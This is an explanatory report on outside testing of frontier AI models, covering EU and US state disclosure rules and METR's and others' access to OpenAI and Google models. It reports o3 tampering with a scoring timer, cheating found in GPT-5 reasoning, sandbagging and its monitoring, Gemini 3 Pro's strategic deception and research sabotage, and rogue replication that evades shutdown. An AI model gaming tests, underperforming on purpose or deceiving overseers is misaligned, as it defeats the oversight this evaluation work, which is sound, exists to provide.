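# External evaluators in frontier AI model reports: who was named and what access they had

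## Who tests frontier models from outside, and what the law asks developers to disclose

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. These companies usually release each one with a report, called a system card or model card. The report describes the dangers the company looked for, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The company's own staff do most of that testing, but many reports from 2025 and 2026 also mention testing by outsiders.

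External evaluators are organisations, separate from the developer, that test a model or review the developer's evidence about it. Their findings can give governments and the public a reason for confidence that doesn't rest on the developer's word, and can show the developer where its safeguards are weak. But evaluators often get only limited access to the model, which weakens their tests. To judge an external evaluation, readers need to know who the evaluator was, how long they had, what exactly they tested and on whose terms.

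### Five evaluators

Two of the most prominent evaluators are publicly funded government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how far models can act without supervision, and how easily a determined user can bypass their safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. CAISI focuses on national security risks, mainly cyber, biological and chemical ones.

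The other three are private. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies what models can do on their own. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR is funded by donations and has said its policy is to accept free model access and computing credits from developers, but no payment for evaluations. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, looks for scheming, meaning that a model pursues an aim while hiding it from the people in charge, for instance by lying about what it did or failing a test on purpose. Philanthropic grants funded Apollo's early work, and it has since taken on commercial work too. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tests what models can do in biology, particularly whether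 they can give someone working with a dangerous virus the practical laboratory help that would otherwise require an expert. Most of its money comes from philanthropy.

All five need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release, regardless of who funds them. Even a state body with a secure budget can end up with only four days to test, and with the wrong version of the model.

### What a report can disclose

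A report can disclose five things about an outside test: the evaluator's name, the access window (the period when the evaluator could use the model), the model version, the depth of access, and the evaluator's independence. An invented case shows why each matters.

Suppose a company called Halden releases a model. According to its system card, an outside evaluator gave the model 40 laboratory problems like those involved in growing a dangerous virus, and the model solved 9. Halden had decided in advance to add stronger safeguards if the model solved 20, so the result looks reassuring.

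Halden doesn't name the evaluator. If it was a biosecurity group that had used the same problems on a dozen other models, the score of 9 out of 40 is informative, and a sceptical reader could write to the group with questions. If it was a consultancy that wrote the problems last month, outsiders can't tell whether the score is low because the model is weak or because the problems were muddled.

Next, the window. With three days, the evaluator can try each problem once, and perhaps never finds out why its software crashed on eleven of them. With five weeks, the same people could have repaired the software, tried better prompts and given the model better tools. This work of getting a model to show its full capability is known as elicitation, and it takes time. A 9 after three days is a weak finding, and a 9 after five weeks is a fairly strong one. (Even the window can flatter the test, since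 an evaluator may have access for five weeks and spend only two days of it testing.)

The version tested matters because companies keep training a model almost until its release. If the evaluator tested a checkpoint (a saved version) from March, and Halden released the model in May after two more months of training, the score of 9 describes a model that no customer will use. The May version might have scored the same, but only Halden could know.

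Depth of access can turn the result upside down. Suppose the evaluator had black-box access, which means that it saw only the model's outputs, and that the model refused 25 of the 40 problems because Halden had trained it to. It solved 9 of the 15 it attempted. A helpful-only version, one that Halden had trained to comply with every request, would have attempted all 40, and at the same rate of success it would have solved 24, which is over the threshold. The published 9 measured Halden's refusal training, and a user who found a way round the refusals would meet the more capable model behind them. With grey-box access, where the evaluator also sees some internal signals, it might have read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, and noticed the model remarking that this looked like a test. White-box access, where the evaluator can see and alter the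 model's internals, would have allowed more searching checks still. (Researchers have proposed finer scales of access than these three.)

An evaluator's independence depends on payment, confidentiality terms and control of publication. Suppose Halden hired four evaluators under contracts that let Halden decide what to publish. Three found scores above 20, and Halden published only the fourth result. Every statement in its system card would be true, but readers would not see the three higher scores. Payment can bias results less visibly, because an evaluator that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to stop testing once it gets a result that suits the developer. Confidentiality terms determine whether the evaluator may disclose that it had only three days to test.

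None of this requires bad faith on Halden's part. An honest company in a hurry could write the same sentence in its system card, and a reader couldn't tell whether the company was rushed or dishonest.

### The EU Code of Practice: who must test

The EU has the most detailed rules on outside testing. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice that independent experts drafted. According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code came out on 10 July 2025 and signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while others must still comply and show it in some other way. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to begin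 enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits signatories to assessing at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. The assessment includes testing the model. Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent external evaluators must test it in addition to the developer, unless one of two exceptions applies.

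One exception is for a model that the developer judges "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared or one that has already been through the full assessment. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and there must be no known difference in design or safeguards that would make it more dangerous. The exception suits smaller and cheaper models. It should not help a company launching its most capable model yet, because such a model will normally beat its predecessor on the benchmarks. However, the comparison is made separately for each risk, so a new flagship could in principle need outside testers for cyberattacks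 and none for manipulation.

The other exception is for a developer that looked for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. If it still has no evaluator, it must treat the missing outside test as an added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. It may release the model if it then judges the risks acceptable.

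To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, sound information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they will see. They must also be independent, which Samwald and colleagues define as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and being free of its control in reaching conclusions. Contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies must protect that independence. The definition doesn't obviously rule out a fee, since an evaluator with twenty clients can take money from one of them without depending on it. An evaluator that gets half its income from a single developer would be harder to call independent, but the drafters give no figure for where dependence begins.

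### Adequate access and the 20 business days

Appendix 3.4 sets out what any team that tests a model should have, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to outside teams. The team should have adequate access to the model. As appropriate, this includes its activations and gradients (internal numbers that show how it processes an input and how its output would respond to changes), its logits (the raw scores from which it picks each word), its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The team should also have information such as the developer's standing instructions to the model, relevant training data and earlier test results. Finally, it should have adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, partly to spot the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

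Testers should also have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. Samwald and colleagues say that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and testing methods. They offer this as an example rather than a minimum, so a developer that allowed ten days hasn't automatically broken its commitment, but it would need to explain why ten days were enough.

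The 20-day figure should be compared carefully with the access windows in system cards, because it covers the whole job, including design and analysis. An evaluator can design its tests before it gets access to the model and analyse the results after access ends. If a system card gives only an access window of twelve days, readers can't tell whether the whole evaluation took twelve days or longer, perhaps thirty.

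The phrase "as appropriate" also qualifies this appendix, so the appendix does not guarantee white-box access for every evaluator. The drafters tell developers to weigh the security risk that deeper access creates, and their security appendix provides for background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to an unreleased model's parameters, the numbers that make it up.

Measure 3.5 covers the period after release. Signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow some basic rules. One rule is that evaluators follow the developer's disclosure procedure, under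 which the developer can't delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. Appendix 3.5, which covers testing before release, has no such time limit.

### Who gets to read the answers

A developer must submit a confidential safety report, called a Model Report, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Several of the report's required contents relate to outside testing.

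Under Measure 7.3(1)(g), the developer either describes the access and other resources it gave to external evaluators, or arranges for the evaluators to send that information directly to the AI Office when the report is submitted. The second option is a good idea, since the evaluators know best what their access was like. But this clause doesn't entitle the AI Office to both accounts, so the Office can't routinely compare them.

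Measure 7.4 requires the developer to attach any available reports from its external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive enough contract could therefore keep a report from being attached. Attaching a report doesn't mean endorsing it, and the evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. If the developer used evaluators, it must explain why it chose them, by reference to the qualifications above. If it used none, it must justify that under one of the two exceptions. Under Measure 7.2, the developer must describe whether and how the evaluators' input affected its decision to go ahead with the model.

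Under these clauses, the AI Office should learn most of the five items. It should learn who the evaluators were, because the developer has to explain its choice of them, and it should learn directly how deep their access was. Any honest description of access and resources should also include the dates and the version tested, though no clause lists them by name. The clauses are weakest on payment. The definition of independence excludes financial dependence, but none of the reporting measures mentions fees, and the qualifications that the developer must discuss are expertise, security and confidentiality.

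The public receives much less than the AI Office. Under Measure 7.7, developers must give the AI Office the full report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it first sends an interim report. That interim report need not include the description of evaluators' access or the evaluators' own reports, so the AI Office may still lack both when the model is already on sale. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, but the measure does not require it to mention evaluators.

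So a company could comply fully with the Code and tell the AI Office everything about its outside testers without publishing anything about them. A system card with little detail therefore doesn't prove that the company told the regulator little.

Most of the big Western developers have signed the EU's AI code. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the relevant one here. Meta is not on the list, and had announced its refusal before the first signatures came in, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the outside testing of eight companies with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5. Four of the eight had made no commitment to those appendices: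 Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish their reports on their own websites, whereas the EU's disclosures go to regulators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). However, the Californian requirement for what the reports must include about evaluators is only one line long.

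The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every developer it covers must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the other steps it took under its own safety framework, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

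The section requires only that, so a developer doesn't have to disclose the evaluators' names, the dates of their access, the version they tested, the depth of their access, who paid them or who controlled what they could publish. The only date the report must give is the model's release date. On a plain reading, a developer could comply by writing that two outside organisations tested the model for biological and cyber risk, or that nobody outside was involved. The law does oblige large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but they can describe their approach without hiring anyone.

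Other parts of the statute strengthen that line a little. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company that called its outside testing thorough when evaluators had only two days could therefore break this rule. Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A system card that contains the required information counts as the transparency report, so system cards are the place to look for it. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so outside testing before release doesn't itself trigger the duty to publish.

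*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The objection seems right about evaluators, because if a system card leaves out the tester's name, no outsider knows whom to ask. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. These audits, which the statute does not include, would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

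The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's clause about the extent of third-party involvement word for word. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Earlier drafts included a third-party audit, but the final law dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and that office may consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could therefore require names and dates by regulation, without new legislation.

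The Illinois General Assembly went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent third-party safety audits. Its clause on transparency reports has the familiar wording about the extent of evaluators' involvement, but from 2028 large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must cover its methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Illinois will therefore require more public disclosure about independence than either California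 or the EU. But the auditor's job is to check whether the developer followed its own safety framework, and it could do that from documents and interviews without testing the model.

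## OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5: METR's access in 2025

METR published six reports on OpenAI models between September 2024 and November 2025. *Evaluation reports*, METR's index of its work, lists all six as partnerships with OpenAI, whereas METR tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without that company's involvement. METR usually published on the day OpenAI released the model, so the launch date was effectively its deadline.

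The first testing windows were short. METR received o1-preview, an early OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering, on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing it on 9 September, three days before its release. It had received the smaller o1-mini on 28 August. In February 2025 it had access to GPT-4.5 for seven days, and only to an earlier checkpoint. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, takes these figures from METR's reports and OpenAI's system cards. Miclchen had an AI model gather them and then spot-checked the results.

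Later in 2025, METR had about three weeks each to evaluate o3 and GPT-5. It could conclude far more about GPT-5, mainly because OpenAI let it see more.

### o3 and o4-mini: fifteen days or three weeks

OpenAI released two stronger reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. In their system card, OpenAI (2025) named five outside testers: METR, Apollo Research, the cybersecurity firm Pattern Labs, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI later that year. According to the card, METR's work "spanned 15 days", but METR's own report, as quoted by miclchen, describes it as taking "only three weeks".

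Both figures are genuine, and they probably describe the same period. Fifteen working days make three weeks, so OpenAI may have counted working days while METR counted calendar weeks. Without start and end dates this remains an inference, but it fits OpenAI's answer to a Future of Life Institute survey. The survey asked for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release, and OpenAI, answering about o3, chose "more than two weeks" rather than "more than three weeks". So no outside evaluator of o3 had more than three weeks of continuous access before release, and METR was at or near the maximum.

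METR estimated that, with a 50% success rate, o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half and o4-mini tasks of an hour and a quarter. Both did better than any other public model and better than METR's earlier trend predicted. METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. In 5 of 24 runs of a task to make a program run faster on a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for instance by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time.

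OpenAI's card reports all of this, including the cheating, but gives less information about the test conditions. METR told its own readers that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and had used only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected that more elicitation would raise the scores. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reproduces the passage. OpenAI stated the fifteen days without commenting on whether they were enough, and its summary of METR's work mentions elicitation only in a general remark that accounting for known gaps may be important.

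The card is also unclear about which version METR tested. Its introduction to the outside tests says that assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, and OpenAI repeated this in its survey answers. But a few paragraphs later in the card, the passage about METR mentions only "earlier checkpoints". Someone who read only the introduction would think METR had tested the released models.

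### What METR couldn't see, and why it wanted more time

METR could see what o3 wrote and did, but it couldn't read the model's internal reasoning, and it had limited information about how OpenAI had built the model. These limits mattered most for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Cheating on a timer leaves evidence in the altered timer, but a wrong answer from sandbagging can look the same as an honest failure. METR saw no signs of sandbagging in o3's outputs, though OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that sandbagging wouldn't necessarily be detectable there. METR therefore had little basis for ruling out that o3 could do more than it had shown in the tests.

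OpenAI did give some evaluators deeper access. It told the Future of Life Institute that the deepest access any of them had was to a helpful-only or base model with no filters. It did not select the two deeper levels the institute listed, an interface for retraining the model and direct access to its internals. Evaluators could send more queries than paying customers, up to a cap.

Time also mattered for elicitation. With o1, the model that followed o1-preview, three engineer-weeks of elicitation had more than doubled an earlier METR score. Three engineers could in principle do that work in one week, but much of it has to happen in sequence, because someone has to run the model, look at where it failed, change the scaffold and run it again. An evaluator with six or seven days might complete that cycle once or twice, and its score would partly depend on how far it got.

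OpenAI likewise warns in its *GPT-4.5 System Card* that its own test results are likely lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance". If that holds for OpenAI's staff, who can start work whenever they like, it must hold more strongly for outsiders who have a week. METR also holds that testing capabilities before release is not enough by itself to manage risk, so giving evaluators more time would not be enough either.

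### The Financial Times report

Five days before the o3 release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the story. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that they sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called the change "reckless".

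METR's record partly supports the newspaper's story. METR had six days of access to o1-preview and seven to GPT-4.5, which matches what the newspaper's sources described. It had fifteen days with o3, which is longer but still far short of six months.

The comparison with GPT-4 is rough. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe that model in August 2022, about seven months before its release, but it never stated how long any one of them had access. For GPT-4o, outside testers as a group had access to various snapshots from early March 2024 until after the launch on 13 May, including about ten weeks before launch. Many of these people were giving general feedback or trying to provoke bad behaviour, and a period that covers a whole programme of such work isn't directly comparable to one organisation's week with a fixed set of tests. Still, the trend the sources described is probably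 real, because they included people doing the testing and the dated windows we have from late 2024 and early 2025 are short.

When a journalist later asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangers OpenAI tracks and the capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. o3 was the first release under that version. The response was weak because the complaint was about how many days testers had, and a company can follow a sound framework and still rush the testing.

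METR complained that three weeks was a short time to test o3. Some press coverage wrongly gave the impression that METR had less time for o3 than for o1. TechCrunch clarified its article on 27 April, saying that METR had not meant to suggest this. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* preserves the note.

### GPT-5: the same three weeks with more to look at

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, shared preliminary results on 1 August, and published its report on 7 August, the day OpenAI released the model. METR said the evaluation took three weeks. The four weeks between the first checkpoint and the release were the longest documented window for any recent model, according to miclchen, though it's unclear whether METR kept its access until the release.

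METR worked on GPT-5 for about as long as it had worked on o3, but this time it could read the model's reasoning traces. OpenAI also supplied background information, partly through what METR calls an assurance checklist. This is a list of questions about the model and the company that an outsider can't answer by running tests. They include whether the company trained the model in a way that would teach it to hide its reasoning, and whether the company knows of a technique that would make the model perform much better than METR has seen.

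This allowed METR to address the question that its o3 evaluation had left open. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading.

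METR was also able to conclude that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks from AI systems speeding up AI research more than tenfold or from rogue replication. In rogue replication, a system acquires the money and computers it needs to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down. "Incremental" meant an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, without risky changes in the model's design or in what it could access. This finding is much more useful than a score for one checkpoint, because a developer may use a stronger successor internally for months before anyone outside hears of it.

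METR called the evaluation a big step forward. I think a sceptic should mostly agree, with the reservation that METR reached its stronger conclusion partly by relying on OpenAI's word more than it had for o3. The finding about underperformance rests partly on traces that METR could read itself, but METR took the checklist answers on OpenAI's word.

METR, like all of OpenAI's outside assessors, worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5 report for confidentiality and accuracy before METR published it. METR's policy is to take no fee for such work.

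Other outsiders also tested GPT-5, but not all were independent, since one was Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The Microsoft AI Red Team, with more than 70 experts, spent several weeks attacking the model, according to a passage of the system card that miclchen quotes.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 4 to 14 November 2025

METR published a dated log of its next test of an OpenAI model, making it the best documented of its OpenAI tests. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks, on 4 November 2025. It received a second checkpoint on 7 November and learned on 11 November that this was the final one. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally run its tests again. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, two days after the warning, and published its report on 19 November, a week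 after the warning. Unless METR states otherwise, every result in the published report dates from after the warning.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) omits all of this. It states that METR's work took two weeks and that METR did it on the locked checkpoint. Both statements are accurate, but a reader would naturally conclude that METR spent two weeks testing the final model.

The rush probably didn't matter much in this case, because the model was so far below the level that would have worried METR. METR's central estimate was that the model could complete tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes half the time, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR removed seven tasks that looked faulty, and to about 5 hours 15 minutes when it also counted the model's cheating as success.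 METR then projected OpenAI's progress forward on pessimistic assumptions and got about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, which was still below its upper limit of 20 hours. It argued that even models at that limit would be too unreliable to automate AI research or to survive while evading human control. A hurried measurement can support this conclusion because even doubling the score wouldn't overturn it, but it would be much less useful for a model near the limit.

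METR's time and access still left gaps in its testing. It tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, which seemed to do worse than METR's, but couldn't complete a like-for-like comparison. It could read the model's reasoning only through a connection without zero data retention, so OpenAI did not promise to delete METR's prompts or the model's replies. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, drawn from two checkpoints, and said it hoped to read the reasoning across all its main tests in future. An automated monitor flagged seven of those transcripts for possible sandbagging, and METR's staff judged all seven to be false alarms. In earlier trials, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples.

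METR assessed GPT-5 for the risk that the model would sabotage work inside OpenAI. It dropped most of this topic for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, explaining that a convincing assessment might need much deeper engagement with the developer.

METR again relied heavily on OpenAI's assurances. The company told METR that it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that it had put no direct pressure on the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. It also said it wasn't relying on the model for critical safety functions. METR published a summary of these statements and rightly warned that it had not verified them and was assuming they were true. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit, so readers can't fully check that limit.

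Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says it did not change any conclusions or soften any language as a result, and that it understood the review to be about confidentiality and intellectual property. But that understanding was informal, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

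### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

On the day METR's report came out, OpenAI published *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which divides the company's work with outside assessors into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts.

METR's tests are independent evaluations, in which an outside group applies its own methods to a model and reaches its own view. OpenAI says that groups working on biology and cybersecurity could test GPT-5 with and without its safeguards, and that several other groups could read its chain of thought.

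In a methodology review, OpenAI runs the tests and outsiders assess how it ran them. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a set of models whose parameters anyone can download. Its staff retrained the models to be as dangerous as they could make them, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated that experiment, so OpenAI showed its methods and results to outside assessors over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the retraining process in response, and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. Such reviewers can find flaws in an experiment, but they rely on the developer for all of its data.

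In expert probing for GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, biologists tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model, then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

"External testing" in a system card could mean any of these, but outsiders control the method only in an independent evaluation. OpenAI lists its work with CAISI and UK AISI separately, alongside red teaming, in which people try to break particular safeguards. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models in a form intended for the public. It grants deeper access, such as a helpful-only model, when it thinks the evaluation requires it.

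OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, and some decline it. Earlier in 2025, it had told the Future of Life Institute only that it paid private consultants "in some instances". Compensation can be direct payment, free use of the models, or both, so an evaluator that declines a fee but accepts computing credits is still compensated by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results, though even an unpaid evaluator may hope to be invited back.

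OpenAI says it reviews and approves what assessors publish, for both confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy review goes beyond METR's informal understanding. Checking a report for trade secrets is fairly mechanical, but reviewers who can check accuracy could also dispute whether a model "sandbagged" or merely failed, by treating that as a factual question. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's reviewers have done this.

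OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts. One requires assessors to get written approval before they publish anything based on their work, and it sets no deadline for OpenAI to respond and no limit on its grounds for refusing. Another exempts results obtained from a version that is already public, which matches OpenAI's survey answer that evaluators may publish freely about a released model if they rerun their tests on it. A tester whose report OpenAI blocked could therefore repeat much of the work after the launch, but customers would already be using the model, and the tester would no longer have the reasoning traces or the versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards include about outside tests, though it shows evaluators its summaries beforehand.

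The extracts are illustrative, so individual agreements may differ. The fullest definition of confidential information in the extracts covers the terms of the agreement itself, so an assessor who signed that agreement would need OpenAI's permission to publish its terms.

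## Google, xAI and Meta: how their model reports identified outside testers

Readers could compare METR's own reports with OpenAI's system cards only because they knew METR was the tester. Google and xAI have mostly described their outside testers without naming them. Meta named one in April 2026 and reported an awkward finding.

Google was vague about outside tests before 2025 too. Its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 said that outside groups had black-box access for "a number of weeks", without saying how many.

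### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late card and a missing name

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a safety report was coming. A week later the report still hadn't appeared, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). UK AISI had tested earlier Gemini models, but Google didn't say whether the institute had tested this one.

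Google published the card on 16 April. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, found no mention of external testing in it. PauseAI says Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April without naming them. Either outsiders tested the model before 16 April and Google left them out of the first version, or they tested it in the twelve days between the two versions.

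The first card also lacked other details. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested in Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* that Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might have a new policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a later version, supports the second explanation because it says a detailed technical report will follow once the 2.5 series is generally available. That is a poor policy because people using the preview were already exposed to any danger from the model.

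Google described its external testing in the technical report it eventually published, and gave more detail in its response to a Future of Life Institute survey. Neither source names the testers. Google chose organisations for their expertise, including companies and civil society groups, and paid them for their time. They looked at cyberattacks, weapons, risks from autonomous systems and harm to society. The deepest access any of them had was black-box access with the safety filters switched off, and the longest continuous access lasted three to five weeks.

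The outside testers chose their own methods, but Google's staff rated how harmful the model's answers were and wrote the reports. A named tester could say whether it would have rated the answers the same way.

The testers with the deepest access almost certainly began after the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a version called Preview 05-06, which dates from 6 May 2025, six weeks after Google first let the public try the model. Google may count this as testing before deployment because the model wasn't yet generally available. Other testers, with less access, may have started earlier.

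In August 2025 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports their complaints that the Gemini 2.5 report was late, that the model card had no substantive detail about external evaluations, and that Google refused to confirm whether UK AISI had taken part. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was keeping its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had undergone checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers".

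Google confirmed UK AISI's involvement in a statement to a magazine five months after the first release. Google did not say when the tests took place or whether UK AISI had access to the model before the public did.

The parliamentarians' strongest complaint was that Google published the model card late. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had promised to disclose what its models could and couldn't do and to be open about its risk assessments, but it published no card for the first three weeks that Gemini 2.5 Pro was publicly available. Their complaint about outside testing was weaker, because the Seoul commitments call for external evaluations only "as appropriate", and a company can satisfy that wording by deciding that no outside test is appropriate.

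### Gemini 3 Pro: "third party evaluator(s)"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The blogger thezvi noted that the safety results came out with the model this time, but he was disappointed that Google still hadn't named the institutions that tested it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the fullest account. Outsiders tested the model in every risk area the report covers, but Google calls them "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether the testing was done by one organisation or several.

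Most of the testers' findings were reassuring. In scenarios about chemical and biological weapons, Gemini 3 Pro might save time for people with technical training, but it gave others little help and sometimes hindered them. The testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. In cybersecurity, it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but had more trouble with hard ones. The testers' own classifier found few overtly harmful answers to about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, though Google doesn't say how many.

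The testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, although it didn't consistently succeed at complex sabotage and was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe through such sabotage on its own. They also found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts reviewed the deception finding and judged it very unlikely to lead to severe harm, because the model was too weak at stealth and at understanding its own situation. In Google's tests, it had solved one of four challenges on stealth and three of eleven on situational awareness.

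Google's argument is reasonable, but the report doesn't say how often the model deceived anyone, or whether "limited" was the testers' word or Google's. It also doesn't give dates for the outside tests, describe how much access the testers had, or mention payment.

Google says that the outside testers evaluated "a similar earlier version" of the model, and that its own capability tests showed no material change between that version and the final one. This is probably enough to show that the weapons results apply to the final model, since those tests concern what the model can do. It is weaker evidence for the deception results, because further training can change how a model behaves without making it more capable.

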